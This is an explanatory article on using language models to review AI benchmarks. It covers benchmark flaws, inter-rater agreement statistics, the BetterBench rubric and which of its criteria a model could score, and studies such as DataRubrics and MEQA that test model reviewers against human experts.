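# Using AI Systems to Review AI Benchmarks

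## What it means to review a benchmark

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers cite benchmark scores when they release a model, and governments have begun to rely on them, according to *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Many benchmarks have flaws that take experts a long time to find, so some researchers have proposed giving part of the work to language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

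A benchmark of school arithmetic might include this task: "A baker packs 144 rolls into boxes of 12 and sells each box for 9 dollars. How much does she earn?" The answer key, the list of correct answers, has 108 for this task. The grading code, a short program, extracts the last number from a model's response and compares it with the key. If a model matches the key on 870 of 1,000 such tasks, its score is 87%.

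Any of these pieces can be wrong. If someone typed 180 into the answer key instead of 108, a model that calculates correctly loses the point. Even with the right key, a response that ends "so she earns 108 dollars for the 12 boxes" loses the point, because the grading code takes the last number, 12, as the answer. Other benchmarks have more parts that can be wrong. A benchmark that tests agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions, also includes an environment such as a simulated website, and the grading code may check the state of the website after the agent finishes.

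In a benchmark paper, researchers introduce a benchmark and argue for what it measures. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026), a survey of nearly 15,000 such papers, required each paper to introduce or substantially update a reusable resource with specified tasks, test materials (or a way to generate them), and a way to score performance. Running existing benchmarks on a new model does not qualify, and neither does releasing training data.

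### The paper, the tasks and the scores

In a text review, the reviewer reads only the paper and its documentation, and judges whether the argument holds up and whether they explain where the tasks came from, who checked the answers and how others can rerun the test. A task audit checks the benchmark itself for defects in individual tasks, answer keys, environments and grading code. Neither can replace the other. Someone who only read the arithmetic paper would not discover the mistyped 180, and an auditor who confirmed all 1,000 answers would still not know whether stories about bakers measure "mathematical reasoning", if that is what the paper claims.

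Human reviewers do not always look at a benchmark's data. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, surveyed reviewers of the dataset and benchmark papers submitted in 2025. Of the 155 who replied, 11% had judged from the paper without inspecting the dataset directly. The respondents were a small, self-selected share of the 2,680 reviewers of these papers, and those who did open the dataset may have looked at only a few items.

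A program can also compute statistics on the pattern of models' scores without any reviewer. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 models on 15 benchmarks. They measured how closely each benchmark's ranking of the models matches those of its peers, how widely it spreads the models' scores, and how often a larger model fails a question that a smaller one of the same family answers correctly. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the published scores of 117 models to rate 158 benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave, and how many capable models have published results on them. GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, ranked 140th.

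Such statistics can show that a benchmark has a problem but not what the problem is. Qian and colleagues turn the share of questions with the "wrong" winner, x, into a score of e^(−12x), so that 1 means no inversions, and they treat anything below 0.4 as a sign of significant quality problems. SIQA, a test of social common sense, got 0.23, which corresponds to inversions in about 12% of comparisons. Errors in the answer key, ambiguous questions or lucky guesses by small models could all produce that score, and somebody has to read the questions to find out the cause. Measuring agreement with peer benchmarks also penalises a benchmark for capturing an ability that the others miss. From here on, "review" means review of the paper and the tasks.

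A reviewer also has to consider construct validity, the degree to which a benchmark measures the ability it claims to measure. If a benchmark's arithmetic tasks had been on the web for years before a model was trained, a score of 87% might reflect memory more than calculation, even if the answer key and grading code were flawless. If most of the failures come from long, tangled sentences, the benchmark is partly a reading test. Establishing construct validity takes an argument connecting the tasks to the ability and evidence that rival explanations of the scores are wrong, which a checklist of dataset properties cannot provide.

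### How a language model acts as a reviewer

Most proposals for model review start from a rubric, a list of criteria with rules for scoring each one. Conferences more often use checklists, on which authors mark "yes", "no" or "not applicable". Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, object that such answers leave out too much and rarely reveal, for instance, that people labelled a dataset with help from a language model. Rubrics can give partial credit. In BetterBench, a rubric that researchers at Stanford published in 2024 and applied by hand, a benchmark earns 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if its authors mention the issue without meeting the criterion, and 0 otherwise.

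A model reviewer is a language model, or an agent built on one, that assesses a benchmark or its paper. It works from a prompt that contains both the instructions and the material to review. For a text review, the prompt typically describes the job, states a criterion, explains what each score means, and includes the text of the paper. It ends with a request for a score, a short reason and the passage the score is based on, in a fixed format that lets an ordinary program extract the score. Whoever sets up the review must decide whether the model scores one criterion per request or all of them at once, and whether to repeat the request, since the same prompt can yield different scores on different runs. A task audit requires an agent when the reviewer needs to run the grading code or work in the environment.

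Researchers call the general technique "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and it is already common as a way to score answers within benchmarks. In 40.3% of the benchmark papers that Wang found for January to August 2026, a language model does some of the scoring, up from 25.8% in the same months of 2024. That kind of judge is part of the benchmark, whereas a model reviewer assesses the benchmark, including any judge inside it.

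Wang's survey used a model to apply fixed criteria to benchmark papers, though the criteria concern what a paper contains, not how good it is. A simple classifier first narrowed about 1.15 million preprints to about 173,000. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, then screened the abstracts. If both the resource and the systems it tests clearly fit the criteria, the model processed the full text, checked again whether the paper introduced a benchmark for language models, and labeled seven features such as subject area and scoring method. The model received text extracted from the PDFs, not images of the pages, so tables and formulas may have been damaged. Wang then checked a random sample of 100 accepted papers and confirmed that 99 belonged.

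That is a good result on an easy question, but the test was limited. The sample included only accepted papers, so it can't reveal papers the model wrongly rejected (Wang checked some rejected papers separately), and the 99 doesn't measure the accuracy of the seven labels. Wang also knew that the model had accepted every paper in the sample.

### Comparing a model with experts

That last point is why researchers test a model reviewer against an expert reference, which is a set of judgements made by qualified people who haven't seen the model's output. Someone who reads a plausible verdict first is likely to drift towards it, which makes the agreement look better than it is. Experts who work blind will also disagree with each other, perhaps more about benchmarks than about other research. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) calls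 the merit of a dataset or benchmark "highly subjective" and adds that such papers are seldom plainly incorrect in the technical sense. Researchers therefore need to know how often two experts agree with each other before they measure how often a model agrees with them.

The obvious measure is the percentage of judgements on which two raters agree. It misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each make 100 judgements on whether a benchmark meets a criterion:

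| | Second rater: met | Second rater: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: met | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First rater: not met | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 of the 100. But both say "met" most of the time, and two people who did that at random would agree often too. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, subtracts this share:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

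Given their totals, both raters would say "met" by chance in 0.88 × 0.87 of cases and "not met" in 0.12 × 0.13, which adds up to about 0.78. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.31 using unrounded figures. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The raters' agreement is therefore less than a third of the way from chance to perfect, which is much less reassuring than the raw figure of 85%.

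If a model replaced the second rater and answered "met" every time, whatever the paper contained, it would agree with the first rater on 88 judgements, more than the human colleague did, but its kappa would be exactly 0. High raw agreement between a model and experts therefore does not by itself show that the model can tell whether a benchmark meets a criterion, especially where most benchmarks pass most criteria.

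Kappa depends on how common each answer is. If the same two raters had agreed on 43 cases of "met" and 42 of "not met", with the same 15 disagreements, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.70. When one answer is much more common than the other, a low kappa may therefore reflect that imbalance as much as the raters, so it helps to see the raw counts too. The simple formula also treats all disagreements equally. On a scale like BetterBench's, a gap between 10 and 15 is less serious than one between 0 and 15, and a weighted version of kappa accounts for that.

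### Why researchers want to automate the work

The main argument for automation is volume. Wang counted 1,683 papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, that introduced or updated a benchmark for language models in January to August 2024. The count for the same months rose to 3,284 in 2025 (up 95%) and 5,734 in 2026 (up 75%). Submissions to arXiv as a whole grew much more slowly. Contaldi (2026), who had an AI agent collect and analyse the server's submission counts, reports that January–September totals rose by 16.6% in 2025 and 30.0% in 2026. Wang's figures count papers, not distinct benchmarks, and the screening may have missed more papers in some years than in others, but only a very large error could explain the difference in growth. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) also reports an increase,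 from 10.07% of the papers in its sample in 2022 to 18.16% in a partial count for 2025.

Conferences, where expert review happens, show less dramatic growth. The NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks received 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, and its chairs think the growth has begun to stabilize. Submissions to one venue may not track the field's output, though, and anyone can download a benchmark from a preprint and use it without peer review. Some of the growth on arXiv may therefore be in benchmarks that no appointed reviewer examines.

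There is less evidence on the supply of reviewers. Winata and colleagues write that conferences have enlarged their reviewer pools, given reviewers more to do and in some cases relaxed the rules on who may review, but they don't quantify these changes. At NeurIPS in 2025 the track had more reviewers than submissions, although each paper needs several reviews. The organisers reported that the pool did not cover every field well. A medical benchmark, for example, needs one reviewer who understands datasets and another who understands medicine. It is reasonable to infer that benchmark papers are multiplying faster than the people qualified to review them, but none of these sources has measured this.

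NeurIPS has already automated the most mechanical part of reviewing a benchmark. Since 2025, authors have had to supply a machine-readable description of their dataset, which the conference's system turns into a short report and a compliance checklist for the reviewer. In a survey, 69% of the reviewers who responded found the reports useful or very useful. Such a program can detect that the licence field is empty, as it was in 11.9% of cases, but it cannot determine whether the people who wrote the answer key knew the subject.

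Winata and colleagues want a language model to do some of that harder part. It would score a dataset's quality from its paper and point the human reviewer to the relevant passages, but they say it should not replace expert judgement. They consider BetterBench the most comprehensive scheme before their own. They criticize it partly because people have to do all the scoring, which limits how many benchmarks it can cover.

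## The BetterBench rubric and which parts a model could apply

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) published a scoring rule for every criterion in *BetterBench*, the scheme that Winata and colleagues wanted to improve on, which makes it useful for finding work that a model could do. They call a benchmark high-quality if users can interpret it, its purpose and scope are clear, and people outside the original team can use it. They wrote 46 criteria for these qualities and scored 24 benchmarks against them. The scoring covered papers, websites and code repositories but not individual tasks or answer keys, so BetterBench is a text review that extends to the repository.

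### How the authors built and applied the rubric

BetterBench began with a literature review, which also covered benchmarking in fields such as bioinformatics and transistor hardware. This was followed by unstructured interviews with more than 20 people: policymakers, benchmark and model developers, model users, and AI researchers. The interviews were the basis for a benchmark life cycle with five stages: design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. BetterBench has no criteria for retirement because most of the benchmarks it examined were still in use.

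BetterBench next turned the goals of each stage into candidate criteria and filtered them. It kept a criterion if benchmark developers control what it covers and if the researchers and interviewees agreed that it was good practice. It dropped criteria that depend on context or that an outsider can't easily verify, such as whether model developers could raise their scores without improving the ability being tested. It also dropped problems that benchmark developers can't solve alone or that need more research. This filter happens to suit automation, because an outsider can check most of the 46 remaining criteria using public material, and a model reviewer is also an outsider.

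Three authors then scored the same benchmark separately to find where they read the criteria differently, and rewrote the guidelines in those places. They showed the result to members of every stakeholder group and revised it again. To score the benchmarks, at least two authors reviewed each one independently and had to agree on a final score. A third could have settled a deadlock, but none occurred.

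Reuel and colleagues don't report how often the two scorers agreed before they discussed their scores. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) does report agreement between human scorers of benchmarks. Two trained outside coders scored published benchmarks from 0 to 2 on a fixed rubric and recorded a quotation and page number for every score above 0. They agreed on 92% of 88 judgements, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. That rubric was different and smaller, so the figure doesn't apply to BetterBench. BetterBench's published scores are a consensus negotiated among people who also wrote the criteria. Anyone who tests a model against those scores can't tell how far two of those people would have differed on their own.

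Instead of giving 15, 10, 5 or 0 points, a reviewer can mark a criterion as not applicable. The score for a stage is the plain average over the applicable criteria. The design average stands alone as the design score. The authors combine the other three stages into a usability score:

usability = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + n₃s₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the averages for implementation, documentation and maintenance, and n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of applicable criteria in each. The formula gives the average of all applicable criteria across the three stages. If all 32 criteria apply, 19 are for documentation, 10 for implementation and 3 for maintenance. BetterBench considers a benchmark reasonably good on either score if its mean is 10 or more.

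Reuel and colleagues scored the benchmarks by hand because the information is scattered across official websites, papers and GitHub repositories, with no standard structure. A benchmark's licence, for example, may appear in the paper, in a separate file or only on a website. This is a serious obstacle for a conventional program, which needs to know where to look, but a smaller one for a language model, which can search free text for a statement in any wording. However, Reuel and colleagues did not test whether a model could do the scoring.

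### What the scores showed

Of the 24 benchmarks, 16 tested foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. The other eight tested more specialised systems, such as programs that learn to play video games.

| Average score | Design | Implementation | Documentation | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 benchmarks | 10.8 | 6.2 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| The 16 for foundation models | 10.6 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
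| The other eight | 11.2 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 10.6 |

(The running text of the paper gives 10.7 for design overall.) Implementation is the weak stage. For 17 of the 24 benchmarks, the developers provided no easy-to-run script to replicate the results in their paper, and for another four the script covered only some results. The average score on this criterion was 3.75, which is consistent with three benchmarks scoring 15, four scoring 10, one scoring 5 and sixteen scoring 0.

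For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the developers neither ran the same model several times nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty. If one model scores 71% and another 70%, but repeated runs of a single model differ by two points, the benchmark hasn't separated the two models. A reader can't know that without repeated runs.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, came last with a weighted average of 5.5. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, got 11.0. BetterBench doesn't specify whether these averages include the design stage, and the only weighted average it defines, the usability score, excludes it. Developers of leading models had reported results on both benchmarks without mentioning the gap in quality, and the UK AI Safety Institute included both in Inspect, its software for testing models.

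Benchmarks with higher design scores also tended to have higher usability scores, with a correlation of 0.69 across all 24. The differences in mean design and usability scores between the two groups of benchmarks were not statistically significant. BetterBench's home page mentions statistically significant differences "within and across both categories", which seems inconsistent with the paper's result.

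Reuel and colleagues didn't test whether benchmarks with higher scores have fewer wrong answers in their keys, or whether they rank models in an order that matches how well the models perform in practical use. They based the criteria on the literature and on agreement among the people they consulted. A model that reproduced their scores perfectly would therefore show only that it can apply this rubric.

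### Forty criteria or forty-six

Published counts for BetterBench differ. The abstract by Reuel and colleagues on the NeurIPS proceedings site gives 40 best practices and 25 benchmarks. The full paper in the same proceedings gives 46 and 24, as do the preprint and the Stanford HAI policy brief.

The preprint's appendices suggest where the 40 came from. They contain a 40-item checklist for benchmark developers and a 46-item scoring guide. The six extra criteria are all in the documentation stage: a permanent identifier for the dataset, machine-readable metadata in a standard format, a standard documentation template, and accounts of how the developers preprocessed the data, how they annotated it and how representative it is. (Statistical significance also moves from implementation to documentation, which doesn't change the total.) Most likely, the authors started with 40 criteria, added six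 about data, and never updated the abstract or the checklist. They evidently scored with the longer list, because they report that almost no benchmark had standardised metadata, which is one of the six. I found no similar explanation for the 25th benchmark.

BetterBench planned to keep adding benchmarks to its online database, which gives a score and an explanation for each criterion and lets visitors suggest new entries. It is unclear how much the database has grown. In September 2026 the project's home page still mentioned 24 benchmarks, the number from 2024, but that figure describes the original study, and the page gives no separate count for the database. Even a database several times that size would be small compared with the 5,734 benchmark papers that Wang counted for the first eight months of 2026.

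### Text, code and judgement

BetterBench groups its criteria by life-cycle stage, which is convenient for developers. For automation, it is more useful to group them by what a reviewer would have to do to assess them. Some require only reading, some require running code, and others require judgement about the subject. The table gives three examples of each, with the scoring guide's rule for full marks.

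| Question about the benchmark | What it takes | Rule for 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have a licence? | Reading | The paper or repository clearly specifies a licence and its conditions |
| How well do people do on it? | Reading | The developers state human performance and explain how they obtained the figure |
| Whom can users contact? | Reading | Contact details are easy to find |
| Does the replication script work? | Running code | A script to reproduce all results in the paper is available |
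| Does the software install? | Running code | A complete and accurate requirements file lists all necessary packages and versions |
| Does the evaluation code still run? | Running code | The developers changed the main files within the last year and an automatic build check passed, or they published a dated statement that they had checked the code |
| Is the metric well chosen? | Judgement | The developers explain their choice of every metric |
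| Do the tasks call on the ability in question? | Judgement | The developers describe, for all tasks, how the ability translates to the task |
| Does the data represent its domain? | Judgement | The developers analyse representativeness in depth, including sampling and possible biases |

The reading questions are the natural place to start with a model. It can quote the sentence that names the licence, for example, and a person can check the quotation in seconds. The model could fill in the checklist BetterBench already has for developers who want a listing in the database, which calls for a justification of about one sentence per item, with page numbers or a quotation as evidence.

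Low scores are harder to check than high ones. A 15 for the licence comes with a passage that anyone can look up, but a 0 means that no licence appears in the paper, the website or the repository, so there is nothing to quote. A model that never opened the right file would return the same 0 as one that searched everything, so a list of the files the model opened would be worth keeping alongside its scores.

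Some criteria hardly need a language model. Under the criterion on user feedback, a benchmark gets 0 points if complaints in its GitHub repository have gone unanswered for more than three months, which an ordinary program can check by comparing dates. A program can also search the data files for a canary string, a unique marker that developers add so that others can filter the test material out of training data. These scores also go out of date. A benchmark with full marks for recently checked code can drop to 0 within a year because nobody touched it. A program can easily repeat the check every month, which people would find tedious.

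In the second group, the scoring rules don't match the questions. The scoring guide never tells reviewers to run anything. A benchmark gets full marks (15) for replication if the script exists, whether or not it reproduces the published numbers. In a footnote, BetterBench calls recent changes to the code "just a proxy" for checking that it is usable, and assumes that an edit plus a passing build check is enough. A model that can only read could therefore apply most of these criteria as written, but its 15 for replication would mean only that the developers had published a script. An agent or a person who can execute the script would have to check whether it works.

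The rubric can also award points for poor judgement if developers explain their choices. Suppose the developers of the arithmetic benchmark from the previous section write that they chose the share of responses whose last number matches the key because it is easy to compute and understand. They can claim 15 points for explaining their only metric, even though it marks the correct answer "so she earns 108 dollars for the 12 boxes" as wrong because the last number is 12. A separate criterion covers validated automatic evaluation. The developers would lose five points on it if they had never validated the grading code, but might lose none if they had validated it badly and described what they did.

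BetterBench deliberately scores whether an explanation is present rather than whether it is right, because presence is easier to agree on and clear-cut rules make scoring relatively objective. This helps a model reviewer as much as a human one. But a model could also match BetterBench's scores closely on "informed choice of performance metric" without being able to recognise a bad metric.

The rules as written still require some judgement. A "general" discussion of how representative the data is earns 10 points, and an "in-depth" analysis earns 15. Reviewers must also decide whether the accounts of limitations, construction and annotation are comprehensive, and two careful readers can disagree about that. People seem to find such items harder. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a validity review of 445 benchmarks, pairs of human reviewers agreed very closely on structured, objective items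 but only 68.1% of the time on average across all 30 items. Tighter definitions of "in-depth" might help both people and models. For instance, a rule could require developers to report at least one number on how well the data covers its domain.

### A small disagreement can change the rating

A few such disagreements can move a benchmark across the threshold of 10. The design stage has 14 criteria. Suppose a reviewer gives a benchmark 15 points on five of them, 10 on three, 5 on four and 0 on two. The total is 125 and the mean is 125/14, or 8.9, which is below the threshold. A second reviewer gives the same scores on eleven criteria (79%) but gives 15 instead of 5 on the other three. This raises the total to 155 and the mean to 11.1, so the benchmark is now "reasonably good".

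Two reviewers could plausibly give the same benchmark 5 and 15 on one criterion. For the involvement of domain experts, a benchmark gets 5 points if its paper mentions the need for expertise without giving details, and 15 if at least one co-author has a professional or academic background in the field. Papers often include little about their authors' careers, so a reviewer who looks the authors up may give 15 where one who relies on the paper gives 5. For the interpretation of scores, developers get 5 if they only acknowledge that users must interpret the scores, and 15 if they explain both how to use them and how not to. A generous reviewer could take a vague paragraph for such an explanation. Over 14 criteria, these errors partly cancel out if they go in both directions, but a consistently generous model's errors would all raise the score.

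Marking a criterion "not applicable" can have a similar effect without adding any points. Suppose the two zeros in the example are for human performance and random performance (the score that guessing would get). If a reviewer decides that people can't do the task and that random performance can't be measured, both criteria drop out. The total of 125 is then averaged over 12 criteria instead of 14, which gives a mean of 10.4. A model reviewer therefore needs explicit rules for when a criterion applies, and it should have to support a "not applicable" with evidence, just as it would a score of 15.

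The usability score is steadier because it averages up to 32 criteria. Three changes of 10 points move its mean by about 0.9, compared with 2.1 for design. But the average design score in the study was 10.8, so an error of two points could move a typical benchmark across the threshold. Anyone testing a model against the authors' scores should report both the differences on each criterion and how often the final rating changes, because a model could do well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

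A mean also doesn't show which criteria earned the points. BetterBench defines a mean of 10 as a sign that a benchmark at least partly meets the criteria on average. A benchmark that fully meets ten design criteria and ignores the other four has a mean of 10.7 and passes, even if one of those four is defining what it tests.

### What the authors left out

The rubric's largest omission is construct validity. Reuel and colleagues say that determining whether a benchmark's approach to a concept really works would presumably require in-depth analysis by experts in the field, and they place this outside the scope of their assessment. Several design criteria come close to assessing validity. The developers of the arithmetic benchmark could earn 15 points for defining mathematical reasoning, 15 for describing how stories about bakers test it, and 15 for explaining why it is useful in the real world.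 They could earn all of these points even if most of the failures on the benchmark came from long, tangled sentences. The criteria have some value because a reader who has the definition is better placed to notice this problem, but full marks on them don't establish validity.

BetterBench describes the result as minimum quality assurance, which is not enough to decide whether a benchmark suits a particular use. The rubric is designed for public benchmarks, and extending it to private ones would take further work.

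BetterBench acknowledges a second weakness: all criteria within a score count equally, although some take far more effort and contribute far more to quality. Comments in the code count as much as an account of where the data came from. The paper also acknowledges that developers could exploit this by targeting the easy criteria. Equal weighting also makes the score depend on how many criteria each topic is divided into. The 40-item checklist has one item on how the developers collected data or designed the environment or prompts. The 46-item guide has four separate criteria for sources, preprocessing, annotation and representativeness. This split increased the weight of data in the usability score without anyone having to justify the increase.

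Still, it isn't obvious what should replace equal weights. With any other scheme, someone would have to justify why, say, a replication script is worth three licences, and a medical regulator and a games researcher would probably choose different weights. The database scores each criterion separately, so users who dislike the weights can apply their own. A model reviewer should also report separate scores, because nobody could reweight a single overall rating or tell from it which criterion the model got wrong.

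The four-level scale also loses detail. A benchmark that barely meets a criterion and one that almost fully meets it both get 10 points. A finer scale would capture the difference but create more borderline cases for reviewers to disagree about.

The rubric also gives no direct credit for correct answers. A benchmark can gain points if its developers documented how they annotated the data and controlled quality, but the key with 180 in place of 108 would score the same as the corrected one. BetterBench considers only information that the benchmark's own developers released. If another team found errors in a tenth of the answers and published them, the benchmark would keep its score unless somebody also reported the errors in its repository and the developers failed to respond.

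## Scoring a benchmark from its paper

An obvious experiment is to have a current model score BetterBench's 24 benchmarks on its 46 criteria and compare the results with the published scores. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published such a study. The nearest recent case is *AutoSciBench* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol rate the quality of benchmarks for scientific agents. Both models give higher average scores to model-made benchmarks than to human-made ones. But they rate tasks, not papers, and the same two models generated the model-made benchmarks, so the higher scores may reflect self-preference. A review of medical benchmarks for which a model drafted the scores is covered later, in the comparison with experts. The other evidence on text review comes from other rubrics, and some of it from other fields.

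### From a PDF to a set of labels

Winata and colleagues describe the most complete procedure. Their rubric, DataRubrics, has ten dimensions: where the data came from, who annotated it, how original it is, how well the paper documents its creation, what the dataset is for, the annotation guidelines, quality assurance, human languages, formal languages such as notations for molecules, and whether the code that built the dataset is public. They applied it to up to 100 papers a year from each of several groups of conferences. A model first selected papers that introduce a dataset, extend one, or run tests on an existing one, so the results cover dataset papers in general, not only benchmark papers.

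DataRubrics uses only the paper, which keeps the procedure simple but leaves out any licence or correction that appears only in the code repository. BetterBench's scorers also looked at websites and repositories, so a model applying that rubric would have to collect those pages before scoring.

The next step is to convert the PDF to text. A PDF records the position of each character on the page, and ordinary extraction tools often scramble tables, figures and the line numbers of anonymous submissions. Winata and colleagues instead use OlmOCR, a model that reads academic pages as images. Mistakes here affect every later step. If a table showing how often the annotators agreed is garbled, for example, the reviewer may conclude that nobody measured agreement.

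GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, then receives the text with a prompt about one part of the rubric, such as data sources or quality assurance. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) provides software that can either send one request per question or ask everything in a single request. Separate requests cost more because the model has to process the paper again each time, but they stop one odd judgement from affecting the next. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding research papers, found that when a model graded several qualities of an answer together, an anomalous score on one could spread to the others.

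Winata and colleagues report the share of papers with each label by conference and year, but don't calculate a total for each paper. They found, for example, that CVPR, a computer-vision conference, consistently had the lowest share of papers with annotation guidelines and quality assurance. For a yes/no checklist, Zhou and Tan's software calculates either a pass rate, which is the share of questions answered "yes", or a weighted version in which some questions count more.

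A pass rate is easy to calculate but may not track what experts care about. Zhou and Tan used four kinds of checklist to score 100 author replies to conference reviewers. The pass rates correlated only weakly (0.19 to 0.27) with the reviewers' ratings. Those ratings presumably depend more on the paper than on the reply, so this is a hard test for the checklists.

### The prompt for quality assurance

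The prompt for quality assurance shows what the model has to decide. It begins with three rules: assess only datasets that this paper introduces, rely strictly on what the paper states, and don't infer anything beyond that. The text of the paper follows, then a definition of the criterion and seven possible labels for who or what checked the data:

- one human expert
- several human experts
- one human non-expert
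- several human non-experts
- an automatic process, such as a program that verifies formulas
- an AI model acting as a judge
- "N/A"

Several labels can apply at once, but "N/A" excludes all the others, and "one expert" excludes "several experts". For each label the model must answer true or false, give the place in the paper and explain its answer. ("N/A" needs only an explanation.)

These labels describe a benchmark without grading it, which is an advantage because several experts aren't always better than an automatic process. For the school arithmetic benchmark, a program that recalculated all 1,000 answers would be a better check than three professors who looked at 50 each. A reader who knows who or what checked the answers can decide whether the check was enough.

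Software forces the model's answer into a fixed structure but doesn't stop the answer from contradicting itself. Winata and colleagues' printed structure would accept a reply that marks both "N/A" and "several experts" as true, because the rule against this appears only in the instructions. An ordinary program could catch such contradictions. The printed structure also defines a field called "Automatic Process" but requires one called "Automatic Verification", so it may not be exactly what they ran.

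Two details of this design would be easy to improve. First, the model gives its true-or-false answer before its explanation. Because a language model writes from left to right, the answer is already fixed when it writes the explanation, which may do little more than justify that answer. The prompt could ask for the passage and the reason first, although Winata and colleagues don't test whether this helps. Second, the prompt asks for a location such as "Section 3.1". A word-for-word quotation would be better, because a program can search the paper for it and reject any quotation that isn't there.

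### When the paper is silent

Suppose the arithmetic paper says only that "three of us checked the answers." The prompt counts anyone as a non-expert if the paper doesn't describe their background. A model that follows this rule will answer "several non-experts" even if all three teach mathematics. The rule stops the model from guessing, but it also makes the model report missing information as a lack of expertise.

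"N/A" has a similar problem. A benchmark gets this label whether its team did no quality assurance or did some and didn't mention it in the paper. That is fair if the aim is to encourage better documentation, but a user choosing a benchmark would want to know the difference.

BetterBench uses "not applicable" differently, for a criterion that doesn't fit the benchmark and is left out of the average. A program that combined the two rubrics without accounting for this difference would also leave out undocumented checks, which should count against the benchmark, so a benchmark would score higher when its paper documented less. A safer set of answers would distinguish four cases: the paper shows that the benchmark meets the criterion, the paper shows that it doesn't, the model found nothing either way, or the criterion doesn't apply.

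Models also sometimes fail to recognise that a criterion doesn't apply, as Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues (2025) report of GPT-4o in *MEQA*, a rubric for question-and-answer benchmarks. SECURE, one of the benchmarks they scored, has predefined correct answers, so the rubric's six questions about human or model graders don't apply to it. SECURE's mean score was 2.7 out of 5. If the other 38 questions all applied and a model gave 1 point on each of these six, the mean would fall to about 2.5. The researchers suggest using one prompt to ask whether a criterion applies and a second to ask for the score, but they did not test this.

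### Choosing a scale

If the reviewer gives numbers instead of labels, the scale affects the result. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on three scales. The items included sentence pairs to compare for similarity, summaries and chatbot answers, but no benchmark papers. The paper measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and is lower when a rater ranks items differently or is consistently too generous. The average model score agreed best with the average human score on a scale of 0 to 5 (0.853), followed by 0 to 100 (0.840) and 0 to 10 (0.805).

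Agreement varied much less between scales than between tasks. On the 0 to 5 scale, it was 0.905 for sentence similarity, 0.582 for summaries and 0.517 for open-ended chatbot answers. Deciding whether a paper's account of its annotation is "comprehensive" seems closer to judging a summary than to comparing two sentences. Agreement also varied by model. GPT-4o alone reached 0.816 across all tasks, while a small Mistral model reached 0.596.

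Raters in this study could use fractional scores. *RPC-Bench* found that decimal scores matched human scores better than whole numbers did, because whole numbers clustered and hid small differences. BetterBench allows only scores of 0, 5, 10 and 15, but it has a written rule for each, which may matter more than the number of levels.

Some evidence also supports dropping the arithmetic altogether. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) reports that, for research papers in general, models may come closer to human reviewers' scores in some settings when they choose a score subjectively than when they add up points under strict rules. But the human scores in that comparison are overall judgements, so the result may not apply to a rubric like BetterBench's, where the separate scores matter.

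### What MEQA tested

Raldua Veuthey and colleagues come closer than anyone else here to testing a model against people on the quality of benchmarks. Their rubric has eight criteria:

| Criterion | Number of sub-criteria |
|---|---|
| Resistance to memorised answers | 5 |
| Robustness to the wording of prompts | 4 |
| Design of the scoring | 2 |
| Design of the human or model graders | 6 |
| Reproducibility | 8 |
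| Comparability between models | 5 |
| Validity | 8 |
| Reliability | 6 |

There are 44 sub-criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Three people and GPT-4o used them to assess nine cybersecurity benchmarks, whose mean scores ranged from 2.7 to 3.6. The three people gave identical scores on more than 80% of the sub-criteria, and their scores never differed by more than one point. Raldua Veuthey and colleagues give no agreement figure for GPT-4o, saying only that its scores tended to match the human ones, particularly when it gave a 1 or a 5.

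The rubric may explain why the model did best at the extremes. It describes a low score and a high score for each of the 44 sub-criteria, but a medium score for only three. The model had to infer what a 2, 3 or 4 meant. So did the human raters, but they may have shared an understanding that wasn't written in the rubric.

A more serious problem is that the printed prompt has no slot for the text of a paper. It gives the model the sub-criterion, followed by "the explanation about how well the benchmark fits this criteria", then asks for a score and shows some examples of scored benchmarks. Raldua Veuthey and colleagues do not say who wrote the explanation.

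If the human raters wrote the explanation, GPT-4o was only converting a person's assessment into a number. An explanation such as "the authors ran each model once and report no uncertainty" already contains most of the answer to a question about statistical rigour. If a model wrote the explanation after reading the benchmark's paper, the test covered a complete text review, but there should have been another prompt for that step, and the paper includes only one. Human authorship therefore seems more likely, although the paper doesn't confirm it. The published prompt shows that GPT-4o was tested on scoring an assessment somebody had already made. It provides no evidence that GPT-4o could find the relevant facts in a benchmark paper.

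Raldua Veuthey and colleagues first tried the prompt without examples, then added benchmarks that people had already scored, which also made the model more accurate. An AI reviewer for a new field would need some human scores before it could start.

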